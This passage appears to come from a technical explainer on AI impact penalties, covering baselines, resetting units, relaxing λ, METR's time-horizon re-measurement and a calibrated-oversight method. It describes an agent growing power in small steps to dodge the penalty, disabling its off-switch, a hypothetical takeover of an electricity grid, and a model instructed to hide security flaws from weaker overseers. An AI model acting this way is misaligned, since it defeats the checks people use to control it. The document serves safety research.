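The result in the top row depends on the cleaner. If the key hung on a hook all year, the robot could take it one step later and lose almost nothing. With γ at 0.99, the value of waiting would be about 10 + 0.99 × 6 = 15.94, so the penalty for taking the key would be only 0.06 before division. Nearly all of the rise would happen when the evaluator learned what the key was for, and learning isn't penalized. Comparing the two choices after several steps of inaction wouldn't help, because the key would still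 be on its hook. So when the key's use is discovered before the robot takes it, the penalty is adequate only if the chance to take the key is about to pass.

The inaction baseline gives a different result for the key, as it did for the storeroom door. If the robot had never acted, the cleaner would have the key. Once the evaluator learns what the key opens, the robot receives a penalty of 6 before division at every step until it hands the key back. Replacing the evaluator while keeping the old baseline therefore penalizes a gain that the stepwise baseline misses.

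The recovery lasts only while designers keep the old baseline. If they also restart the inaction baseline, so that the imagined history begins today with the robot already holding the key, the penalty disappears. Resetting the unit has a smaller effect, which applies to everything the robot does afterwards. A second key worth another 6 would draw a penalty of 0.375 units now that the unit is 16, instead of the 0.6 it would have drawn when the unit was 10.

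### How often the baseline should move

In the key example, the inaction baseline pushes the robot to undo what it did, and designers would be glad of that. The same push caused trouble in the 2019 comparison by Turner and colleagues, which was an ablation, a test that changes one part of a design at a time to see what that part contributes. They ran seven agents on five small boards. An agent passed a board by achieving the best outcome there, which usually meant finishing its task without a particular side effect:

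- Options: don't push a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it.
- Damage: don't bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- Correction: don't disable the off-switch, even though this means never reaching the goal.
- Offset: rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, and don't put it back afterwards.
- Interference: don't stop a moving pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Boards failed | Reason |
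|---|---|---|
| AUP, planning nine steps ahead | None | |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | Offset | It keeps paying for the rescued vase until it puts the vase back |
| AUP with the starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference | It misses delayed effects, and it stops the pallet to keep things as they were |
| AUP that penalizes only losses | Correction | Avoiding shutdown is not a loss |
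| AUP without planning | Correction | It compares only one step |
| Relative reachability | Correction, Offset | It penalizes only losses, and it uses the inaction baseline |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Options, Damage, Correction | It has no penalty |

The penalty fails in the vase example for the same reason it works in the key example. It compares the current situation with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, and in that case the vase would have fallen off the belt and broken. The agent earns the reward for rescuing the vase once, but it is penalized at every later step while the vase stays intact. After collecting the reward, it can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

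Krakovna and colleagues found the same behaviour on a similar board. With the inaction baseline, all of their penalties on absolute change led the agent to return the vase to the belt. One version that penalized only losses avoided this because it ignored how long things take. Lifting the vase off the belt therefore counted as fully reversible and drew no penalty, so the agent had nothing to undo. With the stepwise baseline, the vase stayed safe under every penalty they tried.

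They also tested the starting-state baseline on a board where a belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Agents with an attainable utility or relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt, because a customer eating the sushi would permanently change the starting state. The penalty made things worse here, since an agent without one mostly left the sushi alone and scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is interference.

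The inaction and stepwise baselines differ only in that the stepwise baseline restarts the comparison at every step and the inaction baseline never does, so the ablation also tests baseline resets. Without resets, the agent has a reason to undo its good work. Resetting at every step removes that reason, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to undo anything else, including picking up a key. No schedule of resets can separate the vase from the key, because the difference lies in what people want. A workable compromise might be to keep an inaction baseline for, say, a day and have people review the changes before restarting it, so that they could accept the vase and ask for the key.

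Moving the baseline at every step causes another difficulty, because the baseline then depends on what would happen if the agent did nothing at that moment. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since a crash would spill it too. A new evaluator could introduce this problem suddenly. If the old one didn't foresee the crash and the new one does, the baseline changes from a car on the road to a wreck. If the penalty covers gains, steering is then heavily penalized because it keeps the agent able to do nearly everything.

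Looking several steps ahead, the remedy described earlier for delayed effects, doesn't help with undiscovered options. The agent makes its predictions using the model it has when it acts, so it can predict that a vase will fall off a belt, but not what a key makes possible if nobody has discovered its use.

The evidence on baselines is good for such small experiments. Four of the five AUP variants shared the same model and learned values, so differences among those four come from their design rather than luck in training. But no agent discovered a new option during its test, so the ablation doesn't test resets of the evaluator.

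The two teams also got different results on the off-switch. In the ablation by Turner and colleagues, the AUP agent with the starting-state baseline disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues found that the agent did not disable it under any penalty with that baseline. Tuning may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty on each board and kept the best, while Turner and colleagues ran the ablation at a fixed λ of 0.67.

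Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five boards if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. Tests by Krakovna and colleagues support this on boards like Options, Offset and Interference. They had no stepwise result for the off-switch board because their formula assumes that each move has only one possible outcome, which isn't true on that board.

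### Growing in small steps

Resetting the unit can weaken a penalty even when no new options are found. If the unit is total no-op ability, and waiting for a step doesn't change the agent's ability, then the unit always equals the agent's current ability. An action that raises ability by 1% therefore incurs a penalty of 0.01λ, however able the agent already is. A hundred such actions incur a total penalty of 1.0λ and multiply ability by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. A single action with the same result incurs a penalty of 1.7λ.

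The gap widens with the size of the growth. If the agent multiplies its ability by G in n equal steps, the total cost is

$$\lambda\,n\left(G^{1/n}-1\right),$$

which approaches λ ln G as the steps get smaller. For a tenfold gain the costs are:

| Number of steps | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9λ |
| 2 | 4.3λ |
| 10 | 2.6λ |
| 231 (about 1% each) | 2.3λ |

Suppose λ is 0.5 and becoming ten times as able would add 2 to the agent's task reward. The penalty for a single jump is 4.5, so the agent turns it down. The penalties for 1% steps total about 1.15, so the agent takes them and gains the power that the penalty was meant to deter. For a thousandfold increase, the penalty is 999λ for a single jump and about 6.9λ for the small steps.

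With a frozen unit, the agent can't reduce its total penalty by splitting its growth into steps. The penalty for each step is λ times the rise in ability divided by the starting ability, so a tenfold gain incurs a total of 9λ if ability only rises, and more if it also falls along the way. Resetting the unit occasionally isn't much safer than resetting it continually. If designers reset the unit each time the agent's ability doubles and keep it fixed in between, the first three doublings incur λ each, and the remaining growth from 8 to 10 times the starting ability incurs 0.25λ. The total is 3.25λ, which is much closer to the 2.3λ under continual resetting than to the 9λ under a frozen unit.

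A re-measured reference action behaves the same way if its effect grows at the same rate as the agent's ability. If anything, the assumption about waiting overstates the penalty. When the agent could take the same step a moment later, it loses very little by waiting, so the penalty for each step is even less than 0.01λ.

Under continual resetting, each doubling of the agent's power adds a penalty of about 0.69λ, which fits the relative view of power mentioned earlier. That view is hard to defend if the danger depends on what the agent can do to other people, because their ability to resist hasn't doubled along with the agent's power.

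The same arithmetic penalizes an agent more for giving up power gradually than for giving it up all at once. An agent that drops from 10 to 1 in a single action incurs a penalty of 0.9λ, while one that gives up 1% at a time incurs about 2.3λ in total. Designers who want an agent to hand back power should therefore ask for all of it at once, at least under this unit.

### Keeping the old scores

The learning gain doesn't have to disappear from view just because the penalty can't include it. Designers can measure it when they replace the evaluator, provided that they still have the old one. They would:

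1. Keep a log of the situations the agent has been in, the actions it took, and the situation it expected if it had waited.
2. Train the new evaluator on the same auxiliary goals with the same discount factor, so that the two sets of values share a scale.
3. Score every logged situation with both evaluators.
4. Score every logged action against waiting with both evaluators.
5. Store the two sets of scores side by side before retiring the old evaluator.

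For the post robot, the record would contain these entries:

| Logged item | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Situation after leaving the key | 10 | 10 |
| Situation after taking the key | 10 | 16 |
| Change due to taking the key | 0 | 6 |

The scores rise only when the robot has the key, so the record shows which action mattered. If the update had instead made the robot better at everything, the new scores might be 14 without the key and 20 with it. The designers would then see a general improvement of 4 and a further 6 from the key. They could ask for the key back and waive the penalty for returning it. With only the new evaluator, they would see the score of 20 but not how the robot reached it.

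The log has to hold raw material, such as camera images and files, rather than the old evaluator's summary of them. A log of the one-number summaries used in SafeLife, for example, would have lost any detail that the network left out, such as the key. Learned goals raise another difficulty because retraining the network changes them. A difference between two scores could then come from either the new goals or the agent.

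The old evaluator may also be unable to score situations that involve a new kind of tool. Designers should leave those entries blank, because a zero would mean "no change in power".

### METR's change of yardstick

There is a precedent in the measurement of AI capabilities. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In January 2026 it changed the set of tasks and the software that runs them, which amounts to replacing an evaluator.

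METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the task set grew from 170 to 228, with 73 additions and 15 removals, and that the number of tasks taking people eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 earlier models again on the new set and published the old and new estimates together. Some of the changes were large, as these four examples in minutes show:

| Model | Old task set | New task set | Change |
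|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Opus 4.5 has 2.1 times the horizon of GPT-5 on the old tasks and 1.5 times on the new ones. If METR had measured only Opus 4.5 again and compared its new result with GPT-5's old one, the ratio would have been 2.3, higher than on either task set. The horizon has doubled every 165 days since 2023 by the old estimates and every 131 days by the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty, so the quantity being estimated has changed a little.

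METR also tested the two changes separately. It ran five models on the old tasks and three on the new tasks, each under both software systems. On the old tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes under the old software and 78 under the new. On the new tasks, its horizon was 116 minutes under the old software and 119 under the new. METR concluded that the software accounted for a fairly small share of the overall change. Designers who replace an evaluator and a unit in the same week could likewise score the log with each change alone.

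The precedent also shows how a record develops gaps. Of the 33 models for which METR had old estimates, 19 have no new one. Some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the way they call tools, and some were too far behind the best models of their day to affect the trend. METR ran two models on the new tasks, using the old software, before their developers withdrew them. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it carried the old estimates over into the new series. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as before. But the estimates for both versions of GPT-4 that METR measured again fell, by 35% and 57%. If the estimates for the still older models would have fallen as well, the true long-run doubling time on the new tasks is probably shorter.

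Statistical offices have a similar problem when new goods reach the shops. They can price the old and new baskets in the same month and join the two series there. The joined series correctly tracks price changes before and after the join, but it leaves out whatever people gained when the new goods appeared, because the join sets both baskets to the same level. Joining two series of power estimates this way would remove the learning gain, so the record should keep both scores for the date of the join as well as the joined series.

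In March 2026 METR corrected its estimates again, this time because of a mistake in the analysis. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure included an unintended penalty on steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat. A curve that is too flat tends to put the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, too low for weak models and too high for strong ones. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones, so the January figures above are somewhat too high for the strongest models. METR could make this correction for every model from stored results, without rerunning any of them. It posts new estimates on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons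 of Frontier AI Models*, which still has both the old and the new series and offers the raw data and analysis code for download.

An evaluator of attainable utility could go wrong in the same way, with small errors for weak agents and larger ones for strong agents. Comparing the two evaluators only on situations the agent faced early on could make a faulty replacement look fine.

The choice of logged situations also matters. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons moved by only 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks. METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them, and METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can sway an estimate. A log of an agent's past could easily be as lopsided,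 with thousands of routine deliveries and one entry involving a key. An average over the whole log would hide that entry, so designers should look first at the entries whose scores changed most.

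## Setting the strictness again for a stronger agent

Designers who change the evaluator or the unit have to choose λ again, because the change also alters how much a given λ deters. For example, the office agent's λ of 3 stopped protecting the manager's credentials once the agent's no-op ability rose from 10 to 40. Turner first chose λ by starting with a value so high that the agent did nothing, then lowering it in small steps until the agent became useful.

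### Relaxing λ until the agent is useful

The danger is that a catastrophic plan becomes the agent's favourite before or soon after a useful one does. In 2020 Turner worked out when this can't happen. He scored whole plans instead of single actions. A plan's score for the task lies between 0 and 1, its impact is the total penalty it incurs before λ, and the agent picks the plan with the highest value of score − λ × impact. (Turner wrote this with an allowance R, which equals 1/λ.)

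Suppose an agent's job is to cut the electricity bill of a cold-storage warehouse, and it knows four plans. The figures are invented.

| Plan | Score | Impact | The agent picks it when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | above 0.8 |
| Turn off the lights in empty rooms | 0.4 | 0.5 | between 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Run the freezers mostly at night | 0.7 | 1 | between 0.033 and 0.6 |
| Take over the electricity company's control system | 1 | 10 | below 0.033 |

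Each boundary value of λ is the extra score divided by the extra impact. Moving from the lights to the freezers adds 0.3 to the score and 0.5 to the impact, so the agent does it once λ is below 0.6. Moving from the freezers to the takeover also adds 0.3 to the score but adds 9 to the impact, so the agent doesn't do it until λ falls to 0.033. Turner proved that the extra score per unit of extra impact always gets smaller with each move as λ falls, because the agent makes the moves with the highest ratio first.

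Real designers can't write out this table, since they don't know all the plans. Turner's result needs only four numbers: the scores of the worst and best acceptable plans, the highest impact of any acceptable plan, and the lowest impact of any catastrophe. Here they are 0.4, 0.7, 1 and 10. The argument has two halves:

- The best acceptable plan scores 0.3 more than the worst and has an impact of at most 1. Once λ is down to 0.3, it beats every plan that scores below 0.4, so the agent is doing something useful by then.
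- No plan scores more than 1, and every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10. While λ is above 0.1, a catastrophe is worth less than doing nothing.

Between 0.3 and 0.1 the agent is therefore useful and safe, whatever other plans exist. The width of this range, as a ratio, is

$$\frac{\text{lowest catastrophic impact}}{\text{highest acceptable impact}}\times(\text{best acceptable score}-\text{worst acceptable score}),$$

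which is 10 × 0.3 = 3. A sharper version uses the fact that the agent already has an acceptable plan by the time a catastrophe could tempt it. The catastrophe can then add at most 0.6 to the score, at a cost of at least 9 in impact, so it can't win until λ is below 0.067. That widens the range to 4.5.

The width of the range limits how far designers can lower λ in one step. If they halve λ each time, they can't skip a range with a ratio of 3, so they will find a useful setting before a dangerous one. But if catastrophes incur only three times the penalty of acceptable plans, the ratio is 0.9 and the simple version guarantees nothing.

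The guarantee is relative, so it doesn't determine where to start. Turner gave his readers a puzzle in which a team has proved that its safe range is wide, but nobody has shown that its first setting is on the safe side of that range. His answer was to start with an allowance equal to the impact of making one paperclip. At that λ, the penalty for a plan with that impact equals the maximum score of 1.

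### What changes when the agent improves

The proof applies to one set of plans with fixed scores and impacts. A more capable agent can change the impacts and add plans.

Suppose the unit grows 20-fold, so every impact in the table falls to a twentieth of its old value. The takeover's impact is still 10 times that of the night-time freezers, and the safe range is proportionally as wide as before, but it lies at values of λ 20 times higher. The takeover is now the best plan at any λ below 0.67. Designers who chose 0.5 for the weaker agent, with a wide safety margin, would get a takeover from the stronger one. At that setting, the takeover's value is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, against 0.675 for the freezers.

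Repeating the procedure fixes this if the starting λ changes too. Designers who always start at a λ of 2 are safe after the unit grows 20-fold, but after it grows 100-fold, the takeover is the best plan at the first setting they try. Starting from the paperclip avoids the problem when the paperclip's impact shrinks along with everything else, but re-measuring the reference action doesn't always shrink them together.

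A change in the ratio is worse. Suppose the stronger agent finds a way into the control system with an impact of only 1.2, and the other impacts are as they were at the start. As λ falls, the agent does nothing until λ reaches 0.83 and then goes straight to the takeover. No value of λ makes it adjust the freezers, so careful relaxation can't prevent this jump from inaction to catastrophe, which Krakovna expected from equation 5.

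A more capable agent can also stay useful at a stricter setting. If it works out how to reschedule the freezers with an impact of 0.2, the plan is worth choosing at any λ below 3.5, so the designers could set λ much higher. They would discover this only by starting again from the strict end, since the old λ would still seem to work.

People's standard for what counts as useful is likely to change as well. A company that was happy with a 0.7 from last year's agent may expect 0.9 from this year's. The highest acceptable impact then rises, and the safe range shrinks even if the agent's abilities haven't changed.

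### Relaxing too far

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, raised a simpler worry in 2018, that people will relax the limit too far. Turner made a similar point about competing firms in his 2021 interview with Filan. The warehouse example suggests why this is dangerous. Suppose the designers reach a λ of 0.5, see the agent rescheduling the freezers, and keep halving λ in the hope of something better. Nothing changes at 0.25, 0.125 or 0.0625, but at 0.03125 the agent takes over the control system. The three steps without change would look like evidence that relaxing the limit is safe, but they happened because the agent had no plan between rescheduling the freezers and taking over.

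The procedure also depends on the designers being able to stop the agent. *Towards a New Impact Measure* includes a proof that the agent leaves its off-switch alone whenever the scaled penalty for disabling it exceeds the extra reward the agent expects from staying on. Each reduction in λ lowers that scaled penalty. If λ falls far enough, disabling the switch becomes worthwhile for the agent, and the designers may be unable to raise λ again.

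Turner's result guarantees only the range around the first acceptable plan, which is a reason to stop there, but it gives a company no reason to be satisfied with that plan.

### The SafeLife experiment

No published experiment follows the whole procedure of finding λ for one agent, improving the agent, and finding λ again. The SafeLife work by Turner and colleagues comes closest, because the policy kept improving while the evaluator stayed fixed. The team froze the auxiliary Q-values, then raised λ linearly from 0.001 to 0.1 over the policy's 3.9 million steps of penalized training.

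So λ moved in the opposite direction to Turner's procedure. The agent learned the task under almost no penalty, and the penalty increased as the agent became more skilled.

The levels contain green cell patterns that the task reward ignores. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been if the agent had never touched the level. A score of zero is perfect, and disturbing one pattern adds about 4. The agent earns reward for building grey cells on marked squares in three of the four tasks, and for removing red cells in the other. For comparison, the team trained a second agent with the same algorithm, PPO, but no penalty. The table gives the penalized agent's results relative to plain PPO after 5 million total steps (6 million for the task with many patterns).

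| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build, few green patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build, many green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Build, with new cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |

These are good results for a penalty that nobody designed around green cells. The team tuned its settings only on the first task in the table. With the same settings, the penalty also reduced side effects on the other three tasks, though by less.

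A cruder penalty, applied for every cell that differed from its starting state, produced fewer side effects than AUP on the second and third tasks. The agent with this penalty earned less reward, and on the fourth task, where the board changes by itself, it wandered and usually earned nothing.

Turner and colleagues also varied the final value of λ on the first task. They give the starting value for these runs as 0.01 in one place and 0.001 in another. The last column below shows side effects divided by reward.

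| Final λ | Reward | Side-effect score | Side effects per point of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (PPO) | 31.4 | 4.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | |

A λ of 0.1 halves the side effects with almost no loss of reward. Above that, the agent causes less damage mainly because it does less, and at 5 it stops moving. Reward rises steadily as λ decreases up the table, with no sudden disaster, but this is little evidence that the penalty could be relaxed safely for an agent that has a catastrophic plan available. Each row is a separate run in which λ rose during training, and the worst an agent can do in SafeLife is disturb some patterns. The side-effect figures are also noisy. The default settings gave 28% of PPO's side effects in the first comparison and 52% in this one, on different random levels of the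 same task.

Two other parts of the sweep bear more directly on whether λ carries over to a new evaluator. In one, the team kept the final λ at 0.1 and changed the number of auxiliary goals, training a separate Q-value network for each goal. The reward was 30.9 with one goal, 29.6 with two, 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. Averaging over the goals should have kept the penalty about equally strict. The result surprised Turner and colleagues, who could not explain it. A λ that worked well with one evaluator earned almost no reward with another trained on the same levels.

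In the other, they increased the variety of levels. The penalized agent had 52% of PPO's side effects with 8 levels, 65% with 16, 73% with 32, and 78% with a new level every time. They suspect that a one-number summary of the board can't cover so many levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisy and hard to learn. If so, an evaluator of fixed size protects less as the agent's environment becomes more varied.

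The experiment leaves out most of what happens when a developer replaces an agent with a better one. The policy had the same network and the same actions throughout, and the team never replaced the evaluator or chose λ a second time. The results can't show whether the policy began to exploit gaps in the frozen evaluator as it became more skilled, because λ rose at the same time and could have hidden it. A reviewer asked whether longer training would let the agent overfit the single auxiliary reward and cause more side effects. The published runs stop at 5 or 6 million steps, so they don't answer this.

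### Letting the results set λ

Designers could also let λ adjust itself. The method that Overman and Bayati call Calibrated Collective Oversight does this while the agent is in use. At each step the agent proposes several actions and gives each a score. A group of overseers, usually weaker models, then scores the same actions. An action's penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a safe default action. The system takes the action with the best score − λ × penalty, checks whether it caused harm, and updates λ:

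$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here ℓ is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015.

Overman and Bayati dropped the unit from the formula because λ will be adjusted anyway. Their tests suggest that this works, at least across separate runs. The penalty is the sum of the overseers' scores, so a fixed λ would make it stricter with each overseer added. With λ adjusted toward a 5% target, the rate of harm was 7.1% with one overseer and 4.7% with ten.

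The guarantee comes from simple bookkeeping. Adding up all the updates shows that the number of harmful actions beyond the tolerated share is exactly the total rise in λ divided by η. So if λ can't rise forever, neither can the excess. It can't, because at some ceiling the penalty outweighs any advantage and the agent always takes the default. If λ starts at λ₀ and the ceiling is λ̄, the average rate of harm after T steps is at most

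$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{T}$$

This holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary picks. The bound assumes that the default action is always harmless, that every other action gets some penalty, and that the system learns correctly after each step whether harm occurred. If that feedback arrives a limited number of steps late, the bound gets slightly looser.

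The formula also supports Turner's advice to start strict. If λ starts at the ceiling, the whole run can contain at most one more harmful action than the target allows. Overman and Bayati started λ at 0 in their text-game tests, which leaves more room for early harm.

Their main test used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each problem, with different amounts of effort, and the least thorough fix was the default. Half the time, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each fix, and each call saw only four random files from the project.

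| Setting | Flawed fixes accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system held the rate close to the target, but with a target of 5% it solved about half as many problems as the agent did without oversight, and only slightly more than always taking the default did. It still accepted 15 flawed fixes. In a text-based adventure game with annotations for unethical acts, the rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7% for targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. At the 15% target, the agent earned as much reward as it did without oversight.

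Overman and Bayati also compared their method, which adjusts λ, with AUP at a fixed λ on a grid where wildlife is dense in summer and sparse in winter. Their method earned a reward of 70 and fixed-λ AUP earned 62, at nearly equal rates of harm. In one winter comparison, fixed-λ AUP stood still for up to 33 steps in a row because its λ suited neither season.

### Whether the guarantee survives a new agent

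If a company replaces the agent halfway through, the average still approaches the target, as long as the ceiling covers both agents. But the ceiling can be much higher for a stronger agent. For harmful actions, it is at most the agent's largest possible score advantage divided by the smallest penalty that the overseers give to any harmful action.

In the software test, the largest possible advantage is about 0.92. If the overseers' scores for every flawed fix differ from their scores for the default by at least 1 in total, a λ of 0.92 blocks all flawed fixes. If a new agent hides its flaws so well that the difference falls to 0.05, the necessary λ is about 18. Reaching it could take roughly 58 flawed fixes beyond the target, which over 300 problems would put the rate of flawed fixes 19 percentage points above the target. The guarantee still holds in the long run, but the agent may be out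 of service before then. If the overseers can't tell a flawed fix from the default at all, the penalty is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

The results also have to come from a check the agent can't fool. If a stronger agent's flaws escape the final check too, the system records the flawed actions as harmless and lowers λ by 0.015 each time, so the agent's record improves while the true rate of harm rises.

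No test changed the agent during a run. In the closest test, the share of problems with an instruction to hide a flaw rose from 20% to 80% after 100 problems and fell back after 200. With a target of 5%, the rates in the three phases were 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8%. A rival method, which adjusted a voting threshold, reached 18.2% in the middle phase. This is good evidence that the method can handle an agent that misbehaves more often, but the agent did not get better at hiding its misbehavior. The team also repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 and smaller models from the same family as overseers, and the rates again stayed near their targets. That was a fresh run with a new λ, so it shows that designers can calibrate the method for another agent, but it doesn't show that an old calibration would still work.

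Overman and Bayati say that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. It learns from harm that has already happened, and a target of 5% is meaningless for an event that must not happen even once.

### Holding a cost at a target during training

Constrained reinforcement learning applies a similar rule while the agent trains. Designers choose a cost and set a limit on its average, and training raises λ when the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Turner and colleagues thought the difficulty was listing the constraints, which is about as hard as writing a perfect reward. They didn't test AUP against such a method.

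Automatic adjustment holds the measured cost at its target, so whether it corrects for a drifting unit depends on what the designers measure as the cost. Suppose the warehouse agent's unit has grown 20-fold. If the cost is the number of break-ins that a security team confirms, a break-in raises λ, and λ keeps rising until the penalty is as strong as it was before the growth. If the cost is the power penalty itself, with a limit of 1 unit per plan, the takeover now measures 0.5 units and stays within the limit. The measured cost has fallen, so λ falls too, which weakens the penalty further.

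### Capping capability instead of pricing it

One reader of Turner's proof preferred a fixed limit because a large enough reward can always outweigh a penalty. The reader imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a score of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Turner replied that scores in his proof can't exceed 1. He also analysed the fixed limit, under which the agent takes the highest-scoring plan whose impact is at most R, and proved that if the limit prevents catastrophe at some R, the penalty does too at the same R. In the warehouse, the limit allows the takeover at an R of 10, while the penalty allows it only at 30. The strictness of a fixed limit also changes with the unit of impact. A limit of 5 blocks the takeover at first, but once the takeover's measured impact has fallen to 0.5, the agent chooses it because it has the highest score.

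A cap can limit the agent's capability instead of its impact. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents whose objective depends only on outcomes and imperfectly captures what people want. They prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent can avoid catastrophe only if its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences. An agent that knows nothing about its environment is mostly harmless, but it is also not useful.

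Their remedy is to keep the agent's behaviour close to that of the best such uninformed policies. The agent maximizes its objective minus a penalty for its KL divergence from them, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A parameter that they also call λ sets the strength of optimization, so raising it loosens the constraint, as raising Turner's R does. They prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: for any amount of information, however small, there is some objective and some setting of λ at which the agent does better than the uninformed policies.

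The theorem is encouraging but weak. It guarantees that a good pairing of objective and setting exists, but not that the designers' own objective has a good setting. It gives no method for finding the setting and no estimate of how much better the agent would do. The paper has no experiments. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting capability limits the value an agent can produce, and they suggest having agents keep learning people's preferences during use.

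This distance is attractive for recalibration because it doesn't come from the agent's estimates of its own power, so a better evaluator can't shrink it. But a small distance can still allow a lot of harm. If the uninformed policy would take some action once in a million runs, a distance of 1 (in natural-logarithm units) lets the agent take it in almost one run in ten. A more capable agent would be better at choosing which rare action to take.

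Developers already do something similar. Marklund and colleagues point out that training with rewards often keeps a language model close to its pretrained version, and that developers can also stop training early. Both methods need a reference, and the pretrained version is a poor one for comparing generations of models. When a developer trains a more capable model from scratch, the new model's distance is measured from its own pretrained version, so it incurs no penalty for anything that version can already do.
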